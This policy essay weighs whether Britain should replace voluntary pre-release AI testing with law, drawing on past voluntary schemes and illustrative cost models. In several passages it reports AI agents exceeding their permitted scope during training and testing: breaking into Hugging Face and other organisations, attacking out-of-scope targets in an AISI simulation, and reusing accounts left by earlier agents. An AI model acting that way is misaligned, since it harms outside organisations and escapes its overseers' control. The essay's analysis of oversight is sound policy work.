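British ministers still tend to speak as if the main decision comes at release. In October Kanishka Narayan told developers that if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This is sensible advice, but following it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

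A release test can still detect a dangerous tendency before millions of people have the model. In September, AISI found in simulation that GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its permitted scope, and the test harmed no outsiders. But a release test must cover more than the model's answers to questions, because the incidents of 2026 all depended on what the agents could access. eWeek notes that any future law would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

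### How much weight the incidents can bear

Critics can fairly object that the conditions were artificial and very different from those of someone using a chatbot at work. AISI had turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it stressed that the public cannot buy the models in that form. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT.

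This is a good reason not to predict similar break-ins by public products, but it does little to justify relying on a check at release, because developers normally use weaker safeguards while a model is still private, before they decide whether to sell it. If the public version is much safer than the internal one, more of the danger comes before release.

The incident rate also varied widely with the conditions. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise the rate was one in 12, and for Mythos 5 it was 9 in 43. AISI's task was hard, and its agents had internet access from the start. Its runs also influenced one another, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier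 agent had left behind. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes independent runs, so it would make the AISI figure look more precise than it is.

Even a rate of one in 23,500 matters at the scale of developers' work. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Most of those runs probably carried far less risk than a cyber test, so the rate can't be applied to them directly, but rare events will happen regularly among so many runs.

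AISI identified no real-world harm from its own runs, so critics would be wrong to call them a disaster. They were near misses that could have caused serious harm, and AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert. The other incidents did cause harm. Agents took private material from Hugging Face, and Services Australia had to take a public service offline.

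The companies also deserve credit for disclosing much of this themselves. Two of the three organisations Claude breached had not noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept those cases quiet. OpenAI published a long and often embarrassing account of its mistakes.

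But the disclosures depended on one another. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, which itself followed one by Hugging Face, a victim with a capable security team. Less alert victims might not have prompted any further disclosures. OpenAI would probably have found its agents anyway, given the alert of 19 July, but it is less clear when Anthropic would have searched its records.

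The companies found incidents in training and testing partly because they searched those records. Nobody has published a comparable search of public use, so the table can't show that training and testing are more dangerous than public use. AISI said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The table does show that serious incidents can happen before a release test would take place, since a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that.

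### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions, detected a cyber attack and took many of its online services down as a precaution, though regular payments continued. In the earlier incidents, AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. If AI played a part in this attack, it was more likely misuse, in which a person chooses the target and uses AI to attack it.

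In a single answer to MPs on 30 November, Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", then went further and said that the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that he did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. 10 Downing Street's account kept to the first, weaker wording and said that investigations were continuing.

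The weaker wording is safer. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government has not identified the tools or methods and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. On 2 December, DWP said that it had no evidence of customer data loss and that the investigation was active. A week after the attack, it had restored the main online services for universal credit, state pensions and child maintenance but was still investigating with the NCSC, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. The government had not publicly named an attacker or a model.

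The wider trend makes AI involvement plausible. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The NCSC had seen a marked rise since September but said attackers were exploiting weaknesses that were not new. IBTimes UK reports that, in the NCSC's view, AI had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but had not given attackers abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

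Whether pre-release testing could have helped DWP depends on which model the attackers used, if any. If they bypassed a closed frontier model's safeguards, better testing of those safeguards might have stopped or slowed them. If they used an open-weight model, a warning would have helped only before the developer published the weights. If an older or weaker model was good enough, which is quite possible given the NCSC's remarks, testing the newest models would not have helped DWP, but repairing the known weaknesses in its systems might have.

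## Earlier voluntary schemes that were replaced by law

In 2018 the British government asked makers of internet-connected household devices to fix well-known security weaknesses voluntarily, and very few promised to. For more than a decade it also relied on an agreement with the Chinese company Huawei to examine the telecoms equipment Huawei sold in Britain. Parliament eventually legislated in both fields. American chemical and nuclear companies also ran voluntary schemes, with very different results.

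### The code for household devices

The Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security (IoT means "internet of things") had thirteen guidelines. The government asked manufacturers to start with three: avoid default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. In 2016 attackers had already used malware called Mirai to take over cameras and routers by trying common passwords. They then used about 100,000 of these devices to knock Twitter, Netflix and PayPal offline.

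By 2021 three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, about 1.8 per cent of the 170 UK manufacturers that DCMS, the responsible department, counted in its impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021). A company can follow a code without making a pledge, so product tests are a useful check. The consumer group Which? assessed 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021 and found default passwords in 9.9 per cent of them. Only four had clear information on how long security updates would last. The pledge count therefore understated compliance on passwords but was about right on updates.

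DCMS wrote that the government had always preferred to let the market solve the problem, and gave several reasons why it had not. Buyers can't see how secure a device is, and many assume someone has already made it safe. Manufacturers compete to launch first and gain little from spending on security. When attackers use a hijacked camera to bring down a bank's website, neither the camera's maker nor its owner pays for the damage.

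The department also considered a voluntary security label. It estimated that the label would have a net benefit of £3.7 million over ten years, compared with £6.8 billion for a legal minimum standard. Much of that gap comes from its assumptions that only manufacturers who already met the standard would use the label and that the law would halve cyber crime involving these products, so the estimates are better evidence of what officials expected than of what a label would have achieved.

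The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 gave ministers the power to make versions of the three guidelines compulsory. The regulations took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code (DSIT, *Cyber security of consumer IoT*). *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) tracked one of the three requirements throughout, by checking whether popular manufacturers around the world gave security researchers a way to contact them.

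| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share rose by about four percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, and by about eight a year from 2023 to 2025. It dipped in 2023, when the researchers greatly enlarged their sample. The British law probably explains part of the faster rise, because some of the new policies mention it by name. But the European Union and Australia were preparing similar rules, so the faster rise can't all be attributed to the British law.

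Almost 60 per cent of the manufacturers still had no policy in 2025. Many of them may not sell in Britain, and manufacturers stocked by British shops did much better. Panesar and colleagues sampled the most popular device makers at each of 15 retailers and found that all those sampled at three UK retailers had a policy. The Act puts duties on retailers as well as manufacturers, which may have helped. The product regulator, OPSS, listed no action under these rules among those it published for October 2025 to March 2026, so public punishment seems to have played little part, at least recently.

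### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The arrangement with Huawei was much closer to what AISI does. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors checked each year that the centre operated independently of Huawei's headquarters. From 2014 an oversight board reported annually to the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

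The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board wrote that it could offer "only limited assurance" for 2017–18.

In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). It also found that Huawei had made "no material progress" on the previous year's problems (quoted in Telecoms Tech News, 2019). In its 2020 report, the board found that the testing centre had improved but still gave only limited assurance (Digital Watch, *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual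 report*).

The testers had skilled staff, years of access and Huawei's continued cooperation, but they still could not get the company to build better software. During 2020 Huawei made steady progress on particular faults the testers had reported, yet the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. AI developers can respond to reported jailbreaks in the same piecemeal way.

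The law that followed was about more than Huawei. A government review in July 2019 blamed "inadequate industry practices overall, driven by a lack of incentives" to manage security risks, along with dependence on a few suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Government sets out plans for stronger cyber security controls*. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible, told MPs that the industry's own protections were unlikely to be adequate (UK Parliament's *Government statement on telecoms supply chain review*, 2019). The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 placed security duties on Huawei's customers, the network operators in Britain, and allowed ministers to restrict their use of equipment from designated suppliers.

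It is hard to tell how much the board's findings contributed to the Act. The United States was then pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, and it tightened its own restrictions on the company in 2020. The findings gave ministers public, technical grounds for acting, but ministers might have acted without them.

The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that uncertainty about the Bill had led to a "contractual matter" which in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined under the voluntary arrangement. This lends some support to the fear that legislation would make AI developers less open with AISI, although the board didn't describe the matter in detail and still judged the centre effective.

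### Chemical companies with a velvet glove

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in 1989 to restore its reputation. Public confidence had fallen during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so one company's failures hurt even the careful companies.

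Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. The codes regulated procedures but left results to the companies. For example, a member had to work on reducing its waste but chose its own target. It also graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grade. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments on AI resemble this design, since each developer sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether it has met them.

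King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions of 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so they weighted each by its toxicity and added up the total for each facility:

E = Σ w × e

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical released and w is the weight given to that chemical, which is one divided by the number of pounds a company may spill before it has to report the accident. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Each facility's score was based on the difference between its emissions and an estimate of what a facility of its size in its branch of the industry would normally emit, so a large plant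 did not look bad merely because it was large.

Companies that joined the programme tended to be bigger and better known, and to pollute more than others in the same line of business. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report lower emissions even if the programme had not caused the reduction.

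King and Lenox were cautious about the claim that membership slowed improvement. When they compared each company only with its own record, the effect was no longer statistically significant. However, that test was based on little data, because it could use only companies that joined or left after the start. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster.

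They explained the result by two kinds of opportunism. Poor performers may join to benefit from the other members' reputation, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also claim to adopt the programme without doing the work, which economists call moral hazard. Both are possible only while outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Congress did not replace the scheme with a law. A failing voluntary scheme can therefore lead to a stricter voluntary one, at least when someone can publish embarrassing figures about it.

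### A nuclear scheme that held

American nuclear power companies had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who report his finding, noted that the institute had fewer members than Responsible Care and that government regulation limited competition among them, so a company that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival.

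The institute also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. This is good evidence that companies can supervise one another well, but a poor argument for doing without law, because the regulator could shut down members who ignored their colleagues.

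### Escalation and the threat of law

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described this combination in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company fails to cooperate. They drew the available measures as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and persuasion. The higher levels are warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of a licence to operate. A company that starts cooperating again moves back down.

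Under such a system Halden, the imaginary developer that refused to share its model, would first get a request from AISI, then a formal warning, then a fine, and finally an order to hold the launch. The theory predicts that Halden would usually give in early because it would expect the later steps. AISI has only the base of the pyramid. A government that could only ban launches would not be much better off, because a ban is too drastic a response to a late document, and companies would know that ministers were unlikely to use it.

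Escalation takes time and rests on the assumption that a first offence is tolerable. That assumption is reasonable for a factory that files its reports late, but much less so for the release of a dangerous model's weights, which is irreversible. In such cases a regulator would need to be able to start with some of its strongest measures.

The threat of a new law can work similarly before any regulator exists. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which sets out King's later views, lists pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation among the features of effective schemes. It also reports that the more successful schemes often use third-party checks. These findings rest mostly on comparisons between industries that differ in many other ways, so they are reasonable generalisations rather than measured effects.

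Such a threat works better when an industry has fewer companies. Suppose that voluntary compliance costs a company c, a new law would cost it L, and its own misconduct would raise the chance of that law by d. If avoiding the law is its only motive, it will comply when c is less than d × L. Say c is £1 million and L is £50 million. In an industry of 1,500 companies, one offender might raise the chance of a law by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected loss is then £50,000, so it's cheaper to misbehave and hope that the others don't. In an industry of five, one offender might raise the chance by ten percentage points. Its expected loss is then £5 million, so it's cheaper to comply.

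On this reasoning, the threat of regulation should work well on AI developers if they believe it and want to avoid it. They may doubt it because ministers have been slow to act on Labour's manifesto promise, and some may not mind it, since Amodei is asking for legal duties himself.

The device code suggests that a vague threat of legislation does little to change what companies do. When the government published the code, it said it wanted parts of it to become law, as the lawyers Kim and Kahmann noted, but only three manufacturers made a pledge. Use of disclosure policies rose much faster once the rules had a date and penalties. The government was more specific with telecoms operators. In 2019 it announced new security requirements, said it would legislate for them, and worked with operators to meet them voluntarily in the meantime, according to Parallel Parliament (2019). Operators then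 knew what they would have to do and that waiting would only postpone the cost of doing it.

### Where AI is different

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the compliance rate is a poor measure of whether a voluntary scheme is working. If five of six developers share their models but the one with the most dangerous model does not, compliance is 83 per cent even though the government has missed the model it most needed to see. AI is closer to nuclear power than to household devices in this respect, but AI developers are racing one another, while nuclear companies were shielded from competition.

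Nearly all frontier AI developers are foreign or foreign-owned. Huawei and many device makers were foreign too, but Parliament could regulate their products through British network operators and shops. AI developers can sell directly to British users over the internet. Huawei also had strong reason to satisfy British inspectors if it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. Its own government never asked it to keep new products from those inspectors, whereas the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do so.

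The technology also changes faster. Default passwords were as insecure in 2024 as in 2018, so a law that took more than five years to arrive was still useful. Models beat AISI's Zero Energy test sooner than AISI expected, and a technical threshold written into an Act could be obsolete before the Act took effect. The same speed makes it risky to spend years watching a voluntary scheme fail.

Tests for frontier models are also less mature than the checks used in the earlier schemes. Anyone can check whether a manufacturer publishes a contact address, and engineers had long known what badly written telecoms software looks like, but a frontier model could pass every agreed test and still be dangerous.

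Even the chemical study depended on law for its evidence. American factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. This is true of frontier AI in Britain, where developers have no comparable duty to report.

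## The conditions for moving from voluntary testing to law

Since February 2024 the British government has had a written list of conditions for regulating frontier developers. It comes from the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a consultation response that Rishi Sunak's ministers presented to Parliament on 6 February that year. They expected every country to need AI legislation eventually, and thought voluntary measures could well prove too weak for the risk. But they wanted five things to be true before they passed a law:

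1. They had determined that "existing mitigations were no longer adequate".
2. They had identified "interventions that would mitigate risks in a targeted way".
3. They were "not sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively by all relevant parties".
4. They had assessed that "risks could not be effectively mitigated using existing legal powers".
5. They were confident that compulsory measures would "significantly mitigate risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

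All five conditions have to hold, and even then the government promised only to consider a law. If a minister were 80 per cent sure of each condition and the five were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The conditions tend to be true together, so the real figure would be higher, but requiring all five still favours inaction.

The third condition refers to "all relevant parties", so one important developer that does not cooperate is enough to meet it. On a literal reading, Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access met the condition in September 2026. But the word "sufficiently" leaves room for a minister to reply that one delay, probably at the request of the American government, was no reason to lose confidence in the whole system.

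In the same document, the government nearly conceded that the fourth condition was met. It wrote that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the most powerful models.

The list gives no way to decide whether a condition holds. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked at the time for much sharper conditions, an explanation of how ministers would judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments, and a timetable for checking. The government had suggested thresholds that would combine computing power with measured capability, but those would determine which models a law covers. Ministers would still have to decide when to pass it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argued more fundamentally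 that only hard rules would make companies comply, and that without them the government was relying on companies' goodwill.

### How the plans for a law lapsed

In early 2024 Labour, then in opposition, promised to replace the voluntary regime with a statutory one, according to Taylor Wessing's *No AI specific regulation in the UK yet*. Companies would have had to tell the government when they were developing a system above a set level of capability, and to test it for safety under independent oversight.

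In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed. Labour won the election, and its first King's Speech, which set out its planned laws in July, mentioned placing "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models".

The plan had already weakened by November. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told a committee of lawmakers that testing might stay voluntary (Hersey, 2024, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*). The government still intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, but that alone would have left companies free to refuse a test.

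Ministers did not carry out even the smaller plan. According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion article from spring 2026, they had indicated that a draft bill would be ready by the end of 2024, and later that a consultation was coming, but neither had appeared. Keir Starmer left office in July 2026 without introducing an AI bill.

Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation discouraged other governments from acting. The timing partly fits, but Vallance made his remark after Donald Trump's election and before he took office, so American policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

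Burnham's government also began without a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found in September 2026 that the main proposal before the Commons was a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to prohibit superintelligence. Such bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reported. In August he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This reduced Sunak's five conditions to one, but Narayan did not explain how to tell when it had been met.

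*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in, what incident reporting the government required, and whether it thought those requirements adequate.

Later that month, Narayan said that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. By 8 October, the government could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

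In his speech a few days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the accompanying announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Ministers were considering near-miss reporting, but she pointed out that the duty to report might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and power companies. Her criticism was fair, because a promise to legislate where necessary does not bind a government to act until it defines what would make a law necessary.

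*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

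On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that AI had reached a point where it could "tip into a technology that creates significant harm". LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read out parts of the letter from AISI's directors. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*).

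Burnham said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Yet the legislative step Self reports from that day, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, put no duty on AI developers. It would commit ministers to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought the Prime Minister became "truly exercised" about AI only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter. If so, Burnham changed his mind for reasons that had little to do with how well the voluntary system was working. A government that waits for a shock before legislating may pass a law that addresses the shock but not the weaknesses in testing.

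### Six triggers a government could set in advance

Ministers could avoid this by deciding beforehand which observable conditions, or triggers, would lead the government to move from voluntary testing to law. A law need not follow automatically. For example, ministers could prepare a bill now and promise that, if a trigger were met, they would either introduce it within 60 days or explain to Parliament why not.

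The table gives six possible triggers. The thresholds are illustrative, and a government might reasonably choose others.

| Trigger | What would count as failure | Who could measure it | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier releases tested | AISI tests fewer than 90% in a year, or misses any model more capable than those it has tested | AISI, against a published list of releases | Ministers claimed all recent "core" models from three developers in July; AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at launch; no public list |
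| Days of access | Under 14 days with a near-final model, or under 30 if early results are worrying | AISI, from a log of delivery dates | No published dates; possibly only days for GPT-6 Astra |
| Depth of access | AISI can't tell whether a low score means inability or refusal, or never sees the version due for release | AISI, in a standard statement on each test | OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions in 2025; an MP said AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration |
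| Serious findings acted on | A developer releases a model with a serious flaw unrepaired and gives AISI no written justification | AISI, by testing again | Several known repairs in 2025; no count of findings or refusals |
| Time to report incidents | The government gets no first report within 24 hours of discovery | The body that receives the reports, with checks of company records | OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia after recording the Medicare breach |
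| Reliance on another state's permission | A foreign government's request keeps AISI from a model after its release | The Cabinet Office | Reported White House request; no confirmed access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 41 days |

The first trigger also covers any single model that goes beyond what AISI has already tested, because one missed release can matter more than all the others.

The time limits follow from AISI's 2024 plans for tiered testing. Fourteen days is close to the minimum for a basic test, and 30 days would still be short for a full one.

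A developer could meet both targets with a model whose filters were all running, so AISI would also have to record whether it had access to a helpful-only version and whether it could turn the filters off. AISI already knows this and could add it in a few lines at the end of each report without revealing how the model works.

AISI would need to grade the severity of each flaw it found before telling the developer. Otherwise the two would argue about what "serious" meant with a launch at stake. In 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether the institute had requested safety changes from developers, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. More than two years later, there are still no public totals.

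The 24-hour limit for reporting incidents has a precedent. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* explains that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within the same time. But a limit that starts at discovery would not have covered the weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. A government should therefore also track how long discovery takes, and treat a long delay as a sign of poor monitoring.

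If voluntary testing failed because it depended on another state, the response would need to differ from that for the other triggers, since a British power to require access would not remove American pressure on a company. The government would have reason to negotiate with Washington and build up other sources of information, whatever Parliament did about developers.

By these thresholds, the voluntary system has already failed on incident reporting and almost certainly on reliance on another state. It may also have failed on the share of releases tested, depending on how far Mythos 5.1 went beyond the models AISI already knew. Outsiders can't tell whether it has failed on the time allowed, the depth of access or the response to findings.

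AISI could fix much of that without a new law. Each year, it could publish how many models it asked for and how many it received, the median days of access, and how many serious flaws were still open at launch. These aggregate figures would not name companies, so publishing them would be compatible with the government's refusal to give a running commentary on particular models. Someone else should check the figures, since AISI depends on the developers it would be reporting on. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, would be a natural choice.

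### What a law would have to achieve

A law might not be worth having even if the voluntary system clearly failed, which was the point of Sunak's fifth condition. A simple model helps here, though its numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured most of them.

Let b be the chance that a new frontier model has a serious flaw, d the chance that a test finds it, and H the harm the flaw would cause if nobody repaired it. Let a be the share of models that AISI tests, and r the chance that the developer acts on a finding. Testing prevents the harm only if the model has a flaw, AISI tests the model, the test finds the flaw and the developer acts on the finding. The expected harm that testing prevents per release is therefore b × d × H × a × r.

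Let 1 stand for the voluntary system and 2 for a compulsory one. A law is worth its cost when

b × d × H × (a₂r₂ − a₁r₁) > C

where C is the added cost per release, including staff, paperwork and delay.

Suppose that one model in 50 has a serious flaw (b = 0.02), a test finds it half the time (d = 0.5) and the harm is £10 billion (H). Testing could then save at most £100 million per release (b × d × H), if AISI tested every model and developers acted on every finding. If AISI tests 70 per cent of models under the voluntary system (a₁ = 0.7) and developers act on 80 per cent of findings (r₁ = 0.8), voluntary testing already saves 56 per cent of that, or £56 million per release. The table gives the extra saving from a law in several cases.

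| Effect of the law | a₂ | r₂ | Extra saving per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and response both improve | 0.95 | 0.95 | £34 million |
| Only access improves | 0.95 | 0.80 | £20 million |
| Only response improves | 0.70 | 0.95 | £10.5 million |
| Both improve, but tests find only 5% of flaws | 0.95 | 0.95 | £3.4 million |
| Both improve, but a fifth of releases avoid the UK | 0.76 | 0.95 | £16 million |

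An access power alone produces a little under three-fifths of the full saving, because the developer still decides what to do about a finding. Improving both access and the response to findings saves more than the sum of the separate gains, because the better response also applies to the extra models AISI sees.

The saving is small if the tests are poor. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the law would save £3.4 million per release and could easily cost more than that in delay. Even with good tests, a 30-day delay to each release would cancel the full £34 million saving if each day cost Britain more than about £1.1 million.

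The model also rests on the assumption that testing would be just as good if it were compulsory, which defenders of the voluntary system doubt. With these numbers, and leaving aside its costs, the law would still prevent more harm than voluntary testing as long as the detection rate stayed above 31 per cent. Testers could lose more than a third of their effectiveness before the rate fell that low. That is a fairly wide margin, though nobody knows how much a legal duty would reduce their effectiveness.

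Developers might respond by keeping models out of Britain. If a fifth of releases did so, AISI would lose the chance to test them, and the law's extra saving would fall to £16 million. That figure assumes the models' harm would still reach Britain, as it would if a criminal abroad used one to attack a British hospital. British businesses would also lose the use of those models. If each missing release cost the country more than about £81 million in lost benefits, the law would do more harm than good. This is therefore a serious objection, and a government should ask developers for evidence that they would withhold models, since companies facing regulation have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

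The least certain numbers are the chance of a flaw and the size of the harm. The full saving would be £3.4 million per release if their product were ten times lower than assumed, and £340 million if it were ten times higher. The answer also depends on whether harm outside Britain counts. If only a tenth of the damage would fall on Britain, a government that considered only its own citizens would count only a tenth of the benefit, while its taxpayers paid for the testing.

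The figures for access may be too low because they treat the models that AISI misses as average, when a company has more to lose by sharing a model that it suspects is dangerous. If the extra models that AISI could test under a law were twice as likely to have a serious flaw, better access alone would save £40 million per release instead of £20 million. However, the American request in September seems unrelated to what any particular company wanted to hide.

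A model of release testing also leaves out harm during training and internal use, where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. A law covering those stages would need a separate estimate.

### Whether to wait for harm

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows enough to write a good law. Sunak's government warned that premature rules, even narrow ones, could miss the real risks, quickly go out of date or stifle innovation. The weakness of current tests and the speed with which models beat AISI's Zero Energy range both support this argument.

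Parliament can reduce this problem by putting the duties in an Act and leaving technical thresholds to regulations, which ministers can change faster. The 2024 response proposed "dynamic thresholds". The drawback is that companies would not know exactly what they might have to do next year, and ministers would have wide discretion. That seems tolerable for a duty to supply a model for testing, but it would be more troubling for a power to ban one.

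Others fear falling behind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The argument applies less well to Britain, since most of the companies that AISI tests train their models under American jurisdiction and a British testing duty would not stop them. Johnson's warning about haste is more relevant, because legislators who draft a law in the week after a disaster are likely to draft it badly. This is a good reason to write the bill before a disaster happens.

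Narayan's account suggests a more practical case for patience. Britain had gained unusually good access without a law, and seeking a legal right would put that access at risk for something that might produce less. This argument was persuasive until the White House's reported request in September, when Britain had no legal right to fall back on. A legal right might not have prevented the interruption either, so the episode weakened the case for relying on goodwill more than it strengthened the case for any particular law.

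Those who want to legislate early point to how fast the models are improving. ITPro reports that AISI had found the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it put the figure at under five months. If a bill took two years from drafting to enforcement and the doubling time stayed at five months, models would be able to complete tasks about 28 times as long by the time the law took effect. The trend may well slow, but a government that starts drafting only after it sees serious harm will be regulating much stronger models than the ones that caused the harm.

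Delaying the law also has a cost in the illustrative model. If developers release 12 frontier models a year and the law would save £34 million on each, a two-year delay forgoes about £820 million, before subtracting the law's costs. If the risk is a tenth of that assumed, the figure is £82 million.

After the Hugging Face break-in, ten members of the US House from both parties made a similar argument in a letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They called the summer's incidents "warning shots" and urged Congress to act before a real catastrophe. The conditions of those tests were unusual, so the incidents may not resemble the danger the lawmakers had in mind. But they did show that companies can lose control of their agents without noticing, a failure that could cause more damage as the agents become more capable.

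The more harm a measure could do, the more evidence ministers should need before adopting it. Otherwise, a frightening possibility would be enough to justify early regulation of almost any new technology, and AISI's directors were themselves highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance. A duty to report incidents would do little harm if the fears turned out to be wrong, and it would produce information either way, so the evidence of 2026 is easily enough to justify it. Compulsory access could do more harm by affecting goodwill and launch dates. A power to block releases could deprive the whole country of a useful product, so ministers should need much better evidence before they use it, although they may want to put it into law earlier.

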